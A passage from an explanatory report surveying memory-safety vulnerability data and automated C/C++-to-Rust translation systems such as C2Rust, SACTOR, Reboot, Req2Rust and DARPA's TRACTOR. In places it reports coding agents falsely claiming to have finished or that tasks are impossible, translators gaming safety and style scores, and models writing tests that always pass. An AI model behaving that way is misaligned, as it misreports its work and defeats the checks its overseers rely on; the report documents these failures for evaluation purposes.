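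Developers also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 to the curl project. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers accepted five, all as low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The project had recently raised its threshold for a low rating, so it might have accepted more a year earlier. A project that accepted every report would have recorded nine times as many vulnerabilities from the same code.

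Real differences between the projects remain. A browser runs untrusted scripts that constantly create and destroy objects, so it has many chances to use an object after freeing it. Much of curl's work is deciding whether to trust a certificate, which cookies to send and when to reuse a connection, and it can get these decisions wrong without any memory error. Years of testing have probably also removed many of curl's easier-to-find memory bugs. AI tools can now find faulty decisions that fuzzers miss. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AISLE's engineers and their tools with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year.

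### A rough formula

A simple product gives a first estimate for any project:

**share removed = m × f × p**

*m* is the share of the project's vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs, *f* is the fraction of those bugs that are in the code being moved, and *p* is the fraction of the bugs counted by *f* that the move prevents. The table shows the results for a project with *m* = 70% and for curl, using *p* = 1 for a perfect move and an arbitrary *p* = 0.9 for an imperfect one.

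| Project | Code moved | Removed if *p* = 1 | Removed if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% project | all | 70% | 63% |
| 70% project | half | 35% | 31.5% |
| curl, 2026 | all | 17.3% | 15.6% |
| curl, 2026 | half | 8.6% | 7.8% |

Moving half of curl's code to a memory-safe language would have prevented about seven of 81 vulnerabilities. In a project where memory-safety bugs make up 70% of vulnerabilities, moving half the code would remove about twice as large a share as moving all of curl would.

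The formula treats all vulnerabilities as equal, although some are more serious than others. Using Android's figures for 2022, a perfect migration of all C and C++ code would have removed 36% of all vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. An owner worried about a capable attacker should therefore use the memory-safety share of serious vulnerabilities, if there are enough of them to estimate it. The formula also ignores any new bugs that the translation introduces, which would have to be subtracted.

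The rows for half the code assume that the bugs are spread evenly. Chromium's developers say theirs are, at least across the parts of the browser. Suppose instead that half of a project's code contained 80% of its memory-safety bugs, and that those bugs made up 70% of its vulnerabilities. Moving that half would remove 56% of the vulnerabilities instead of 35%. Choosing the right half would then remove more vulnerabilities than any likely improvement in *p*.

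### New code or old code?

Google argued in 2024 that new code should be the first priority in moving to memory-safe languages, because developers find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so older code has fewer left. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, the fraction remaining after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation uses an average of 2.5 years, so e^(−2) of the vulnerabilities remain after five years, and new code has 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured longer lifetimes in open-source software, which give a factor of 3.4.

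Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and whose new code shifts to memory-safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, memory-safety bugs fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing. Google concluded that rewriting all existing code is unnecessary, and recommended spending the money on making Rust and C++ work together.

But code gets safer with age only if somebody finds its bugs. The measured lifetimes cover only bugs that have been found, so a flaw that everyone has missed for 20 years isn't in the data. AI tools can search old code as easily as new, so their discoveries are a good test of the argument.

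Some of the bugs they have found are very old. Mozilla's clean-up of Firefox in April 2026 turned up a 20-year-old bug. In June AISLE announced six vulnerabilities in curl, including what it called the oldest security issue ever reported there. Curl's list gives the version in which each flaw first appeared. Of the 21 entries from June and September, five (24%) had survived for more than ten years, including one from version 7.7 (2001) and one from version 7.10.6 (2003). With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, fewer than 2% of vulnerabilities should last that long, and with the longer lifetimes, about 9% should.

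New code still did badly. Ten of the 21 flaws arrived with version 8 or its updates, which means after March 2023, in a program almost 30 years old. So Google is right that recent changes carry more than their share of the risk, but it seems to have underestimated how many flaws survive in old code. (Twenty-one flaws in one heavily searched program is a small sample.)

The old flaws found in curl are also a weaker argument for Rust than they seem. The two oldest are not memory-safety bugs. One could make curl reuse a connection without fully checking its certificate settings, and the other could leak login state to another site. A faithful Rust translation would have reproduced both. Of the four C mistakes on the list, one dates from 2015 and the rest from 2023 or later.

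Even if Google's decay rates are right, old code can contain more bugs in total, because there is usually more of it. If a project has ten times as much five-year-old code as new code, and the old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line, the old code still has 1.4 to 2.9 times as many vulnerabilities in total. The decay may also be much slower outside companies like Google, because old code gets safer when people find and fix its bugs. Android has paid staff to do this, whereas the neglected libraries that Bradley and Sastry want to rewrite may have one volunteer.

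Google's advice made sense when rewriting code took a lot of work. Writing new code in a safe language is still the easiest step, since someone has to write that code anyway. But AI agents can now port a program the size of curl to Rust within weeks, so the effort of conversion is a weaker reason to leave old code alone, particularly code that is exposed to attackers and that nobody has examined closely.

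### The case for starting with parsers

In an NDSS keynote, Wallach suggests migrating parsers before other old code. An attacker often controls the files and messages that a parser reads and can use them to exploit parsing bugs such as Heartbleed, so Wallach calls parsers the outer edge of every program's attack surface.

Complicated formats make this worse. Wallach shows the number of CVEs related to PDF files rising from 3 to 181 a year over 18 years. Simple formats also lead to vulnerabilities. He had Gemini compile a list of vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries that read JSON, a text format for data, and warned that Gemini can make mistakes. In one case, a string ending in a backslash made the library cJSON read past the end of its buffer, and in another, a large file made json-c write out of bounds.

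Wallach says that hand-written parsers in C and C++ are "arguably" the source of 80% of CVEs, but he doesn't show how he gets that number, and curl's recent record doesn't fit it. The four C mistakes on the September list all involve using an object after freeing it, in code that manages connections, streams and encryption libraries, and none looks like an ordinary parsing error. Attackers can easily reach parsers, which is the better reason to start with them. A parser is also often a separate component with a clear input and output, so a team can replace it without changing the rest of the program.

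Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions, according to Vander Stoep. Chromium's "Rule of 2" forbids code that combines untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ parser for web data therefore has to run in a separate, restricted process, which uses extra memory and sometimes adds too much overhead for a feature to ship. A parser in a memory-safe language doesn't need a separate process, and Chromium's developers have been removing several C++ parsers that ran in one. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes a similar replacement in the phone's modem, where Google added a Rust parser for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

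A parser in a memory-safe language can still do harm if it misreads its input, because programs base security decisions on the parser's output. Wallach counts injection attacks as attacks on parsers for this reason. A Rust parser can also still have memory errors if it uses unsafe code. CrabbyAVIF, the source of Android's one near miss, is a parser, and Wallach's JSON list includes a Rust library that accessed an uninitialised pointer.

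## How does software translate C into Rust?

A translation removes more memory-safety bugs when the Rust compiler can check more of the new code. Transpilers, which convert source code by fixed rules, have turned C into working Rust for years, but most of their output is unsafe. Language models write much safer Rust but make more mistakes. The strongest systems of 2026 are agents, language models that run the compiler and the tests and repeatedly correct their work. They can translate programs of tens of thousands of lines within days, though the new program usually still behaves differently from the old one in places. Translation of C++ is less advanced.

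### What C code leaves out

The C declaration `int *p` makes `p` a pointer to an integer, but it doesn't show whether there is one integer or a thousand, whether `p` can be null, which part of the program must free the memory, or how long the memory stays valid. Rust has different types for these cases, so a translator needs this information before it can write the first line of a function.

| C code | What the translator must work out | Possible Rust |
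|---|---|---|
| `int *p` | Does `p` own the memory? Can it be null? Is there one integer or many? | `Box<i32>` (an owner), `&i32` (a borrower), `Option<&i32>` (possibly absent), `&[i32]` (many, with a length) |
| `char *s` | Is this text or raw bytes? | `&str`, `&[u8]` |
| `void *data` | What type of data is really there? | a generic type |
| `union` | Which member is in use at the moment? | an enum, which carries a tag |
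| `static int n` | Does the program ever change it? Do several threads share it? | a constant, an atomic integer, a `Mutex` (a lock with its data inside) |

Sartakov argues in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) that most of these questions concern what the programmer intended, and the syntax alone does not settle them.

Aliasing, where two pointers hold the same address, also makes translation difficult. The blog kirancodes.me describes a C function that swaps the numbers at two addresses. The obvious Rust version takes two references through which it can change the numbers, but Rust forbids two such references to the same variable at once. If a translator cannot establish that callers always pass different variables, it has to use raw pointers and unsafe code.

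Macros cause trouble because C replaces them with ordinary code before compilation, so a tool that reads the result cannot detect them. Programmers often use macros to build several versions of a program from one source. SPHINCS+, a digital signature program, has 128 versions. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) reports that an early attempt to translate it with an agent hard-coded one version and broke the other 127.

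Some C programs have no faithful Rust translation. One that Schesch and Ernst tested writes past the end of an array. This is undefined behaviour, so no Rust program is certain to reproduce the result.

### C2Rust

C2Rust, the best-known transpiler, translates C into Rust without changing how the program handles memory. It uses the C compiler Clang to parse the program into a syntax tree, converts that tree piece by piece into a Rust syntax tree, and prints the result as source code. Every C pointer becomes a raw pointer. The array access `ptr[n]` becomes `ptr.offset(n)`, with no bounds check, because C2Rust has no information about the array's length. The translated program still calls C's standard library, now through Rust's foreign function interface (FFI).

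Wallach shows the effect on a very small C program, which takes a name from the command line and prints a greeting:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

C2Rust turns these three lines into 36. This is the central part, slightly shortened:

```rust
unsafe fn main_0(argc: c_int, argv: *mut *mut c_char) -> c_int {
    printf(b"Hello, %s\n\0" as *const u8 as *const c_char, *argv.offset(1));
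    0
}
```

Most of the other lines convert the command-line arguments from Rust strings into C strings, so that this function can receive them in the form a C program expects. An idiomatic version is as short as the original:

```rust
fn main() {
    let name = std::env::args().nth(1).unwrap_or_default();
    println!("Hello, {name}");
}
```

The two Rust programs behave differently when the user gives no name. The C2Rust version, like the original, passes a null pointer to `printf`, which is undefined behaviour. Wallach notes that the program will crash, though some C libraries print "(null)" instead. The idiomatic version greets an empty name. This is safer but changes the program's behaviour, and in a larger program somebody would have to decide whether the change was acceptable.

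C2Rust is a useful starting point because its translations are faithful. Larson (2025), in *Translating C to Rust*, lists rav1d, a Rust port of the video decoder dav1d, among C2Rust's real uses. Schesch and Ernst ran C2Rust on 338 test cases from TRACTOR, DARPA's program for translating C to Rust, and it passed 204. All 128 builds of SPHINCS+ failed because two files declare the same function name with different return types. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust did at least as well as the agent that Schesch and Ernst built in 2026, which passed between 197 and 203 depending on the software that ran it. But about 70% of the Rust it produced was unsafe, so the translation had removed few of the reasons to leave C.

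### Inferring who owns the memory

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can recover some of the missing facts. A tool can then clean up C2Rust's output in several passes, each of which replaces one unsafe feature. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, illustrate this with a function that rounds a fraction down to an integer. Its first line looks like this in C, in C2Rust's output and after the clean-up:

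```
int frac_to_int(struct frac *f, int *res)                    // C
unsafe fn frac_to_int(f: *mut frac, res: *mut i32) -> i32    // C2Rust
fn frac_to_int(f: &frac) -> Option<i32>                      // cleaned up
```

The calling function allocates the fraction and keeps using it after the call, so its pointer owns the fraction and becomes a `Box`. The pointer `f` only gives temporary access to the fraction, so `f` becomes a reference. If a programmer later tries to free the fraction inside `frac_to_int`, the program will not compile. In C, the same change would cause a use-after-free.

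The other pointer, `res`, is the address where the C function writes its result. The function's return value only shows whether the division worked, and division by zero fails. A caller could ignore the failure and print whatever was at that address before. Another pass can recognise this pattern and rewrite the function to return the result directly as an `Option<i32>`, which holds either an integer or nothing. The caller must check which it holds before using the integer.

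Several research tools handled parts of the translation before 2025. Crown infers which pointers own memory, and Laertes replaces raw pointers with safe references where it can. Hong and Ryu's analyses work out which lock protects which data, and also handle unions where a separate tag records which field is in use.

In practice the gains have been small. In Schesch and Ernst's tests, Laertes reduced the unsafe share of C2Rust's output only from 70% to 66%. Crown changed nothing in the smaller programs and crashed on SPHINCS+. The tests put both tools at a disadvantage because C code had to be able to call the translated functions, which usually means those functions must accept raw pointers. But a few pointers that Laertes cannot convert can also force a large group of related pointers to stay unsafe, as Le-Anh, Le and colleagues note in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from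 C to Rust* (2026). More generally, Wallach says that code analysis fails when a program's behaviour is too convoluted.

### Language models and compiler errors

A language model can use names, comments and familiar patterns to guess what the programmer intended. It may recognise a hand-made linked list, for example, and replace it with `Vec`, Rust's standard growable array. It also makes mistakes, many of which the Rust compiler catches.

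Even the hand-written greeting code on Wallach's slide contains a type error, which the version above corrects. If the name is missing, the code supplies `&String::from("")`, a reference to an empty string, where Rust needs the string itself. The compiler would reject this with a message that gives the line and the expected and actual types, which is enough for a person or a model to see that the `&` must be removed.

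Translation systems automate this exchange. They compile the model's code, put any error messages into the next prompt, and ask for a corrected version, until the code compiles or the attempts run out.

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The benchmark consists of 100 C repositories from GitHub, which average 958 lines and include compilers, data structures, network tools and cryptography. For each, people designed a safe Rust interface, with types and function signatures but empty function bodies, and adapted the C tests to Rust. A translation succeeds only if it fits the interface, compiles and passes every test.

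OpenAI's o3 produced 35 translations that compiled on the first attempt, of which 19 passed the tests. After three rounds of revision based on compiler errors, 68 compiled and 31 passed. The compiler checks types and borrowing but not whether a program computes the right answer, so a program can compile and still fail its tests, as more than half of these did. When o3 also received the results of failing tests, 48 passed, the highest score in the study.

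CRUST-Bench is easier than a real migration in one important way, because its hand-written interfaces already specify which arguments each function borrows, which can be absent and which carry a length. C code leaves these decisions open.

### Combining rules and models

C2SaferRust splits C2Rust's output into units of fewer than 150 lines and has a language model rewrite each unit in safer Rust. Its output passed 154 of Schesch and Ernst's 338 cases, 50 fewer than the C2Rust code it started from. In making functions more idiomatic, C2SaferRust changed their signatures, so C programs could no longer call them.

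Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SACTOR*, avoid this problem by separating behaviour from style. Their system works through a program twice:

1. SACTOR splits the C program into types, global variables and functions, and orders them so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on. The model translates one piece at a time into Rust with the same interface as the C original, using unsafe code where necessary. SACTOR links the new piece into the rest of the C program through the FFI and runs the whole program's tests. If they fail, the model tries again, up to six times in all.
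2. The model then rewrites each piece in idiomatic Rust, with hints from Crown about which pointers own memory and which lead to arrays. These pieces no longer accept C's types, so the model also describes how the C values correspond to the Rust ones. SACTOR uses the description to generate adapters, which let it go on testing the pieces inside the C program.

On 200 small programs from two older collections, SACTOR's best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly translated 93% of those from one collection and 84% of those from the other. Larger projects were much harder. When Zhou and colleagues ran SACTOR with GPT-4o on 50 of the CRUST-Bench projects, the first step succeeded completely on 32, and the second, which produces idiomatic Rust, on only 8 of those 32. The idiomatic code that passed contained no unsafe blocks.

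The choice of model clearly affects the results. On libogg, a multimedia library of about 2,000 lines, GPT-4o produced idiomatic versions of 53% of the functions, and GPT-5 did so for 78%. Both models completed the first step for every function, so the difficulty lay in making the code idiomatic. Both are old models by now.

Researchers disagree about whether C2Rust's output is a good place to start. Sartakov starts there and has an agent rewrite one function at a time, so that a complete, working program exists throughout. When a rewritten function fails a test, the system traces the old and new versions and shows the model where they diverge. Sartakov applied this to iodine, a network tool with about 12,500 lines of C. Schesch and Ernst found that translating the C source from scratch worked better than repairing unsafe Rust. They are probably right about current models, because C2Rust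 discards the comments and macros that might help a model understand the code. Sartakov's method still suits an owner who needs a working program during the migration.

### Planning a whole project

A large project doesn't fit into one model response, so skeleton-first systems start by outlining the entire Rust project, including its files, types and function signatures, with placeholders for the function bodies. The model then fills in the bodies, each of which must fit the signatures around it.

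This has not worked well on its own. Le-Anh and colleagues tried EvoC2Rust, a system of this kind, on eight C repositories of 11,000 to 84,000 lines. None of the translations compiled, whether the model was Kimi-K2-Instruct or GPT-5.4. They attribute the failures to dependencies between modules, which are hard to keep consistent across a whole repository.

RustPrint first documents the C project, describing what each part does and how data moves between the parts. Agents use this documentation to plan and write the Rust code, compiling it as they go. RustPrint then documents the Rust project in the same way, compares the two descriptions and adds whatever is missing. Finally, it translates the project's tests and corrects the code that fails them.

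All eight translations compiled for RustPrint, C2Rust and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, so compiling no longer distinguishes the tools much for programs of this size. Using Kimi-K2-Instruct, RustPrint passed 95% of the translated tests, compared with 80% for Claude Code. RustPrint also scored 93% for preserving features, compared with 53% for Claude Code. The test results are the fairer comparison, because the feature score comes from a language model that compares documentation, and RustPrint revises its code to make the documentation match.

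### The agents of 2026

Schesch and Ernst leave most decisions to the model. Their system, ACTOR, consists mainly of two prompts for an ordinary coding agent. The first is to translate the project, compile it and fix the errors. The second is to write tests that run the C and Rust versions on the same inputs, and to correct the Rust wherever the results differ. The agent must reproduce the C program's behaviour even where it looks like a mistake.

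Their CRUST-Bench results are far better than those from 2025. They left out 13 of the 100 projects because the test suites contained errors, which the benchmark's creators have since fixed. ACTOR passed 56 of the remaining 87 without access to the benchmark's tests, and 82 with access. Much of the progress comes from better models. GPT-5.4 passed 50 of the 87 in a single response, with no feedback.

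ACTOR's true success rate without the tests is probably higher than 56 out of 87. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that it passed only after seeing the tests. In 21 of them, the tests required something that the C program doesn't do. For example, one C library prints a line break after each entry, but the Rust test required text without one. ACTOR made real mistakes in the other five. Counting the 21 as correct gives 77 out of 87. However, Schesch and Ernst were judging their own system, and they had tuned its prompts on the same benchmark.

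When the agent wasn't told to compile, read the errors and try again, its score fell from 56 to 31 because it stopped too early on hard projects. When it had the benchmark's tests, removing that instruction lowered its score only from 75 to 73. This fits Wallach's remark that AI gets stuck when it has no clear criterion for success and no feedback on its errors.

TRAIL, which Wang, Gu and colleagues describe in *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026), uses one agent to derive translation rules from its failures and another to write small C programs designed to break those rules. A rule about strings, for instance, has to specify whether the length includes the zero byte at the end. TRAIL revises a rule only if the new version solves the problem the old one failed on. Its translations compiled 23.1% more often and were correct 15.9% more often than those of the strongest earlier system that used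 a language model. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 58% would count as 16%. Intel's IDEAS, which Arvinte and Cornelius describe in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026), aims for better code generation and large-scale equivalence testing.

### Reboot and the language interpreters

Interpreters, the programs that run scripting languages, often process untrusted input, so their memory-safety bugs are especially dangerous. They are also hard to translate function by function. A feature such as exception handling involves code in many files, and no single function does anything testable on its own. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, built a system called Reboot that divides the work by feature instead:

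1. Agents list the interpreter's features and plan an order in which to remove them.
2. They remove the features from the C program a few at a time and test each smaller version. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the last version can do little more than print a fixed piece of text.
3. They translate this smallest version into safe Rust.
4. They put the features back into the Rust program in the opposite order and test it at every level.

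Each level is a complete program, so the agents can reorganise its data structures as long as the tests pass. When they restored regular expressions to mujs, for example, they had to replace a C mechanism that jumps out of nested functions after an error. The Rust functions return the error to their callers instead.

Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't, or that a task is impossible when it isn't. Reboot uses other agents to compile the code, run the tests, review the result and notice when the main agent is repeating itself. A person intervenes only if these agents cannot solve the problem.

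Reboot translated six interpreters (awk, picoc, gnu-bc, wren, mujs and pocketpy) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed a person to intervene 1 to 11 times, for about five minutes each time. All six translations passed every test in the suites that Reboot had used, and 62% to 92% of separate tests that it had not used. Wang and colleagues also ran the agents without the feature-by-feature plan, and found that the plan improved pass rates on the separate tests by 6% to 20%.

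The results on the unseen tests matter most to an owner. The translations failed 8% to 38% of these tests, even though they passed all the original ones. The original suites exercised 74% to 88% of the lines of C code, which is probably more than the tests for many neglected libraries do.

Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter mujs before translating it, and the memory-safety bugs among them were absent from the Rust version. Most of the translated interpreters were slower than the originals, with median slowdowns of about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

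### How does automated Rust compare with human Rust?

Code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) compares automated and human translations of seven small Unix tools, including `cat`, `pwd` and `tail`. Volunteers had rewritten these tools in Rust by hand. The automated versions came from C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym. TranslationGym has a language model translate each function directly from C and repairs the result using compiler and test feedback. Tadesse and colleagues collected warnings from GPT-4o and from Clippy, a standard checker for poor style and likely mistakes in Rust code. They sorted the warnings into 18 categories and counted them per thousand lines.

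The human-written code was significantly better than C2Rust's by both measures (p = 0.0005 with Clippy and 0.001 with GPT-4o). C2SaferRust did not differ significantly from C2Rust. TranslationGym came closest to the human code. The difference between them was not significant, but with only seven programs the study could easily have missed a real difference. The human code also had faults, particularly in readability, documentation and use of Rust idioms.

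Counting warnings per thousand lines favours the automated translators because they produce much longer programs. C2Rust's versions of the seven tools have about 65,000 lines in total, TranslationGym's about 23,000 and the human-written ones about 10,000. The tool `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, has 5,859 lines in C2Rust's version and 163 in the human-written one. Counting warnings per program would have shown a wider gap between the automated and human-written versions.

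In one example, C2SaferRust rewrote a function that receives a raw pointer and removed `unsafe` from its signature, but the function still follows the pointer. Safe code can now call it with an invalid address without a compiler error. A reviewer who looked only at functions marked unsafe would miss this security risk. None of the three translators is an agent like ACTOR or Reboot, so newer systems may do better. Still, a low count of unsafe functions is weak evidence of safety by itself.

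### C++

Much of the software that would gain most from migration, including Chromium, is written in C++, which is harder to translate than C because more of a program's behaviour is implicit. For example, when an object goes out of scope, its destructor runs without an explicit call and may close a file or release a lock. The compiler also generates code from templates, and several functions can share one name. The rule-based tool Cpp2Rust supports only part of C++, and most earlier work with language models dealt with fragments or single files.

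In November, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented *Req2Rust*, which they call the first system to translate whole C++ projects using language models. Req2Rust first lists what the Rust version must preserve, such as public functions, responses to errors and effects on files or other resources. It uses this list to design the Rust project, then creates a skeleton with placeholders and fills them in. An agent then repairs the project using three checkers, which look for compiler errors, differences from the C++ behaviour and avoidable unsafe code.

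None of the seven projects in the main test compiled before the repairs. When Wang and colleagues left out the behaviour checker, all seven compiled but passed only 28% of their tests.

With all three checkers, Req2Rust passed 91.9% of the tests on these projects of 5,000 to 15,000 lines. Claude Code, running the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), passed 69.5%. More than half of that gap comes from one messaging library, paho.mqtt.cpp, where Claude Code passed 3.3% because it had changed functions that the tests call. On the other six projects, Req2Rust averaged about 91% and Claude Code about 81%.

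A harder evaluation used five modules of the operating system OpenHarmony, where the new Rust code had to work with surrounding C++ code. Req2Rust passed 87.9% of the tests, while Claude Code passed 45.4%. Req2Rust's worst result was 56.3%, on a database module.

Req2Rust produced more unsafe code than Claude Code in the OpenHarmony modules, about 1.1% against 0.03%, but Claude Code's figure was lower partly because it left out necessary calls. The window manager has to call the system's C++ graphics service, which requires unsafe code in Rust. Req2Rust kept those calls and put them in separate adapter modules. Claude Code largely replaced them with ordinary Rust variables that recorded the state of the windows.

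## What has DARPA's TRACTOR program shown?

Under TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), DARPA pays six teams to build C-to-Rust translators and has an outside laboratory test them. In the first evaluation, the teams' systems correctly translated most of a set of small C programs. Intel, which leads one of the teams, has also converted a 112,000-line program into Rust with no unsafe blocks. That translation compiled but didn't work properly until people repaired it, and they checked only a small part of what the program does.

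### What the program is for

Wallach dates the idea for TRACTOR to December 2022. DARPA announced the program in July 2024, took proposals until November and started work in June 2025. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the goal is Rust that matches a skilled Rust developer's work in quality and style, which rules out the kind of code C2Rust produces.

Chatbots could already translate C when DARPA announced TRACTOR. In DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), Wallach said that anyone could paste C code into a chatbot and ask for safe Rust, and that the result was "often very good, but not always". He wanted to make the results dependable enough for organisations with no other option. He told Hurley (2024) that they have too much old code to pay enough people to rewrite it by hand.

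### How the testers judge a translation

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' translators. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria in rough order of importance: correct behaviour, safety, performance and idiomatic style.

A translation is correct if it gives the same output, error messages and return code as the C program on every test input. A translated library must also leave its data in the same state. The teams see some of the C projects six months before an evaluation, but not others. The translators never receive the laboratory's test inputs for any of the projects.

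Undefined behaviour complicates this, because the C standard gives no right answer to compare with. The laboratory treats the compiled C program as the reference, so if that program reliably prints a certain number, the Rust version should print it too. For now, the automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, and the testers examine those cases separately and informally. A buffer overflow is undefined behaviour, so the pass rates don't show how a translation responds to the inputs an attacker would choose. Okhravi and colleagues think it is unclear what a translator should do with such code, but they consider a silent change in behaviour the most dangerous choice.

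Safety is also hard to score. The laboratory modified the Rust compiler to count the operations that require an unsafe block, which is more informative than counting the blocks. But the count can't show whether an operation was necessary. One team's translator wrote a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that let C programs call it. The wrapper should have passed each call to the safe function, but it contained a complete copy of the function's logic and never called the safe version.

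Style scores can be gamed in similar ways. For example, a translator can switch off Clippy's style warnings for a whole project. Human reviewers therefore also grade each translation from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including ownership, error handling and documentation.

By September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries of small test projects and three larger ones:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
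| Battery 01 | small programs that don't use heap memory |
| Project 00 | a library that generates Perlin noise, a kind of smooth random pattern |
| Project 01 | SPHINCS+, the digital signature program with many versions |
| Battery 02 | small programs with heap memory, several pointers to the same changeable data, function pointers and file access |
| Project 02 | a heavily modified libgit2, the library version of the Git version-control system, with around 100,000 lines |

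Battery 02 still leaves out concurrency, assembly code and data structures with cyclic ownership. These are common in operating systems and firmware, so good results on both batteries would not show that a translator can handle such software.

### The first results

In early 2026 Wallach thought it was too soon to say which teams were winning. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) does cite some scores from the program's first evaluation report. On Battery 01, the six teams passed an average of 82.2% of the programs. The best team passed 98.7% and the worst 48.0%.

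Battery 01 programs don't use heap memory, so they can't free a heap object too early or free it twice, and the battery leaves out many of the bugs that make migration worthwhile. A translator that ignores safety can also match the C program's output without much difficulty. C2Rust, whose output is mostly unsafe, passed nearly all of the TRACTOR cases outside SPHINCS+, so a score of 98.7% is impressive only if the code is also safe.

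Farrukh and colleagues, who are not one of the six teams, tested their own system, ORBIT, on 13 of the 15 programs that the teams had failed most often. ORBIT directs an off-the-shelf coding agent. Between two and four teams had succeeded on each of the 13 programs, for a total of 38 successes in 78 attempts (49%). ORBIT succeeded on 9 of the 13 (69%). The comparison favors ORBIT, because the programs were chosen for the teams' failures and because Farrukh and colleagues wrote tests by hand for ORBIT to use as it worked. Even so, outsiders with a general-purpose agent seem to have been competitive with DARPA's teams less than a year into the program.

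Some of ORBIT's failures came from small differences between the C and Rust libraries. C's `pow` function, which raises one number to the power of another, calculates in double precision even if its inputs are single precision. ORBIT replaced it with a Rust function that works in single precision, so a few results differed slightly. In another program, C's `fputs` stopped writing at the first zero byte, while the Rust replacement wrote everything.

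### The teams

Wallach says the teams' approaches range from machine learning to programming-language theory. Galois, a company that helped develop C2Rust, is working with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes two tools. CRISP rewrites C in small steps. A language model makes the changes, and conventional program analysis guides and checks them. CLEAR compares the C and Rust versions to verify that they behave alike. It also covers concurrent programs, which the test batteries do not cover.

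The University of Wisconsin–Madison leads ForCLift, a project with Berkeley, Illinois and Edinburgh that has a $5 million DARPA award. It uses verified lifting, which looks for a cleaner, higher-level version of a piece of code and proves that the two are equivalent. Verified lifting has worked in several narrower fields, but Alvin Cheung, one of the investigators, calls extending it to C and Rust "a complex and unsolved problem" (Barrett-Wilt, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). Aarno Labs leads a fourth team, whose project, Tenjin, combines refactoring the source code with translating it in several stages (Aarno Labs, 2025).

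These are statements of intent rather than results, but two of the ForCLift investigators, Somesh Jha and Varun Chandrasekaran, helped write SACTOR, the two-pass translator. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, ran 34 of SACTOR's published translations on new inputs and found defects in five. All five had passed SACTOR's own tests, which is a reason to want the proofs that ForCLift promises.

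### How Intel's IDEAS works

Intel has published much more about its system, IDEAS. IDEAS uses the language model for little except translation, whereas agents such as ACTOR and Reboot make most of their own decisions. In IDEAS, ordinary software chooses the next piece of code, collects the context, stores the result and runs the tests. Arvinte and Cornelius wanted a translation that stays stable as it grows, so that a Rust developer can review and change it.

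The system works through a C program one symbol at a time, where a symbol is a function, a data structure or a global variable:

1. IDEAS analyses the program and puts the symbols in order, so that each one comes after the symbols it depends on. Symbols that depend on one another in a circle form a group, which the model translates together.
2. For the next symbol, IDEAS builds a prompt from the C code, the relevant Rust that already exists, and examples of how the rest of the C program uses the symbol.
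3. The model writes the Rust version. Each file begins with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block. If the code doesn't compile, the model tries again, up to a set limit.
4. The model writes a wrapper through which the remaining C code can call the new Rust. A standard tool, bindgen, generates the wrapper's signature, and IDEAS rejects the wrapper if the model changes even one byte of that signature. Wrappers may contain unsafe code.
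5. IDEAS replaces the C symbol with the wrapped Rust, builds the mixed program and runs any tests that exist. If a test fails, the model translates the symbol again from scratch. Otherwise IDEAS goes on to the next symbol.

At the end, IDEAS removes the wrappers, which also removes the unsafe code. C programs can then no longer call the translated code, so an owner migrating a library gradually would have to keep the wrappers for some time.

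With this procedure, a half-finished translation is still a complete program, partly in C and partly in Rust, that the owner can test. SACTOR works similarly but starts with unsafe code, which IDEAS always keeps out of the main translation.

Data structures need the most care, because a wrong choice early on can spoil every function that uses the structure. In one of Intel's tests, a C structure called `stbds_array_header` has a field, `hash_table`, of type `void *`, so the structure's definition doesn't show what type of data the field points to. A function elsewhere in the program treats the pointer as the address of a `stbds_hash_index`. IDEAS ranks the C functions that use a structure, with those that handle void pointers first, and puts the highest-ranked ones in the prompt. Given this context, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the type `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>`, an owned index that may be absent,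 in all ten attempts.

The model also writes code that converts a structure from C to Rust and back, and a test to check that nothing is lost. The test can expose a bad structure before any function depends on it, but Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model can defeat this check by writing tests that always pass.

Intel's DARPA agreement also helped fund Dawn Song and Jingxuan He's work on *Generative Compilation* (2026), which gives a model compiler feedback while the model is still writing the code. IDEAS gives that feedback only after the model has finished a symbol.

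### Results on 80 small projects

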